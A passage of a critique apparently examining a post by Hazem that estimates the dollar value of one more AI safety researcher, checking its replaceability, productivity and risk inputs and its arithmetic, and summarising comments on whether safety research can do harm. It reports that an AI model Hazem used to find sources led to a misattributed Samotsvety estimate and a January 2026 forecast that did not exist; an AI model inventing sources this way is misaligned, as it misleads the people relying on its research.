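- a career of 3.6 years before AI overtakes human researchers, equal to 1.7 years of an average researcher's work
- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job

Hazem called the last input, replaceability, a judgement call. The supporting evidence in the post is that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. But more applicants per job should make a junior easier to replace, so if anything this points to a lower figure. To compare Hazem's figure with the three cases, we should set A to zero, because Hazem treats the alternative career separately. The junior then adds 32% of what she produces, the engineer 27% and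 the senior 71%. The junior's figure is close to Hazem's, but both are guesses, so their closeness doesn't confirm either.

Hazem assumed that a beginner produces 30% as much as the average researcher, based on a finding that the less productive half of academics at Norwegian universities produced 15% of the output. The study covered tenured staff, so it doesn't show what beginners produce.

In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, pointed out that the 0.75% wasn't their estimate. Their 2022 estimate was 25%, and a January 2026 forecast that the post also attributed to them didn't exist. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, added a notice saying other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The result is proportional to the risk, so using the group's 25% would raise it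 33-fold, to about $170 million a year, a larger effect than any plausible change to the 30% would have.

The published total may also contain Taylor's original mistake. The post puts the whole field's work at about 15,000 researcher-years. If each doubling of that work cuts the risk by 5%, adding 1.7 researcher-years cuts it by about 0.0008% in relative terms. With the other inputs unchanged, one more researcher is worth about $2.5 million a year, half of what Hazem reported. Either the spreadsheet divides the field's total effect among its members, or it uses a number that isn't in the post.

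Michael Dickens commented that the post's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. He believed much of it already had, by making AI easier to sell. Hazem suggested a 10% chance that the work increases risk by as much as it would otherwise reduce it, which would lower the estimate by only a fifth. Dickens thought it was more important for people to explain why past work had done harm and how theirs would avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote that the whole difficulty is having a positive effect at all, since even worthless research draws attention away from better work. If he is right, v may be negative for some hires, and hiring them would do less harm if they were easy to replace.
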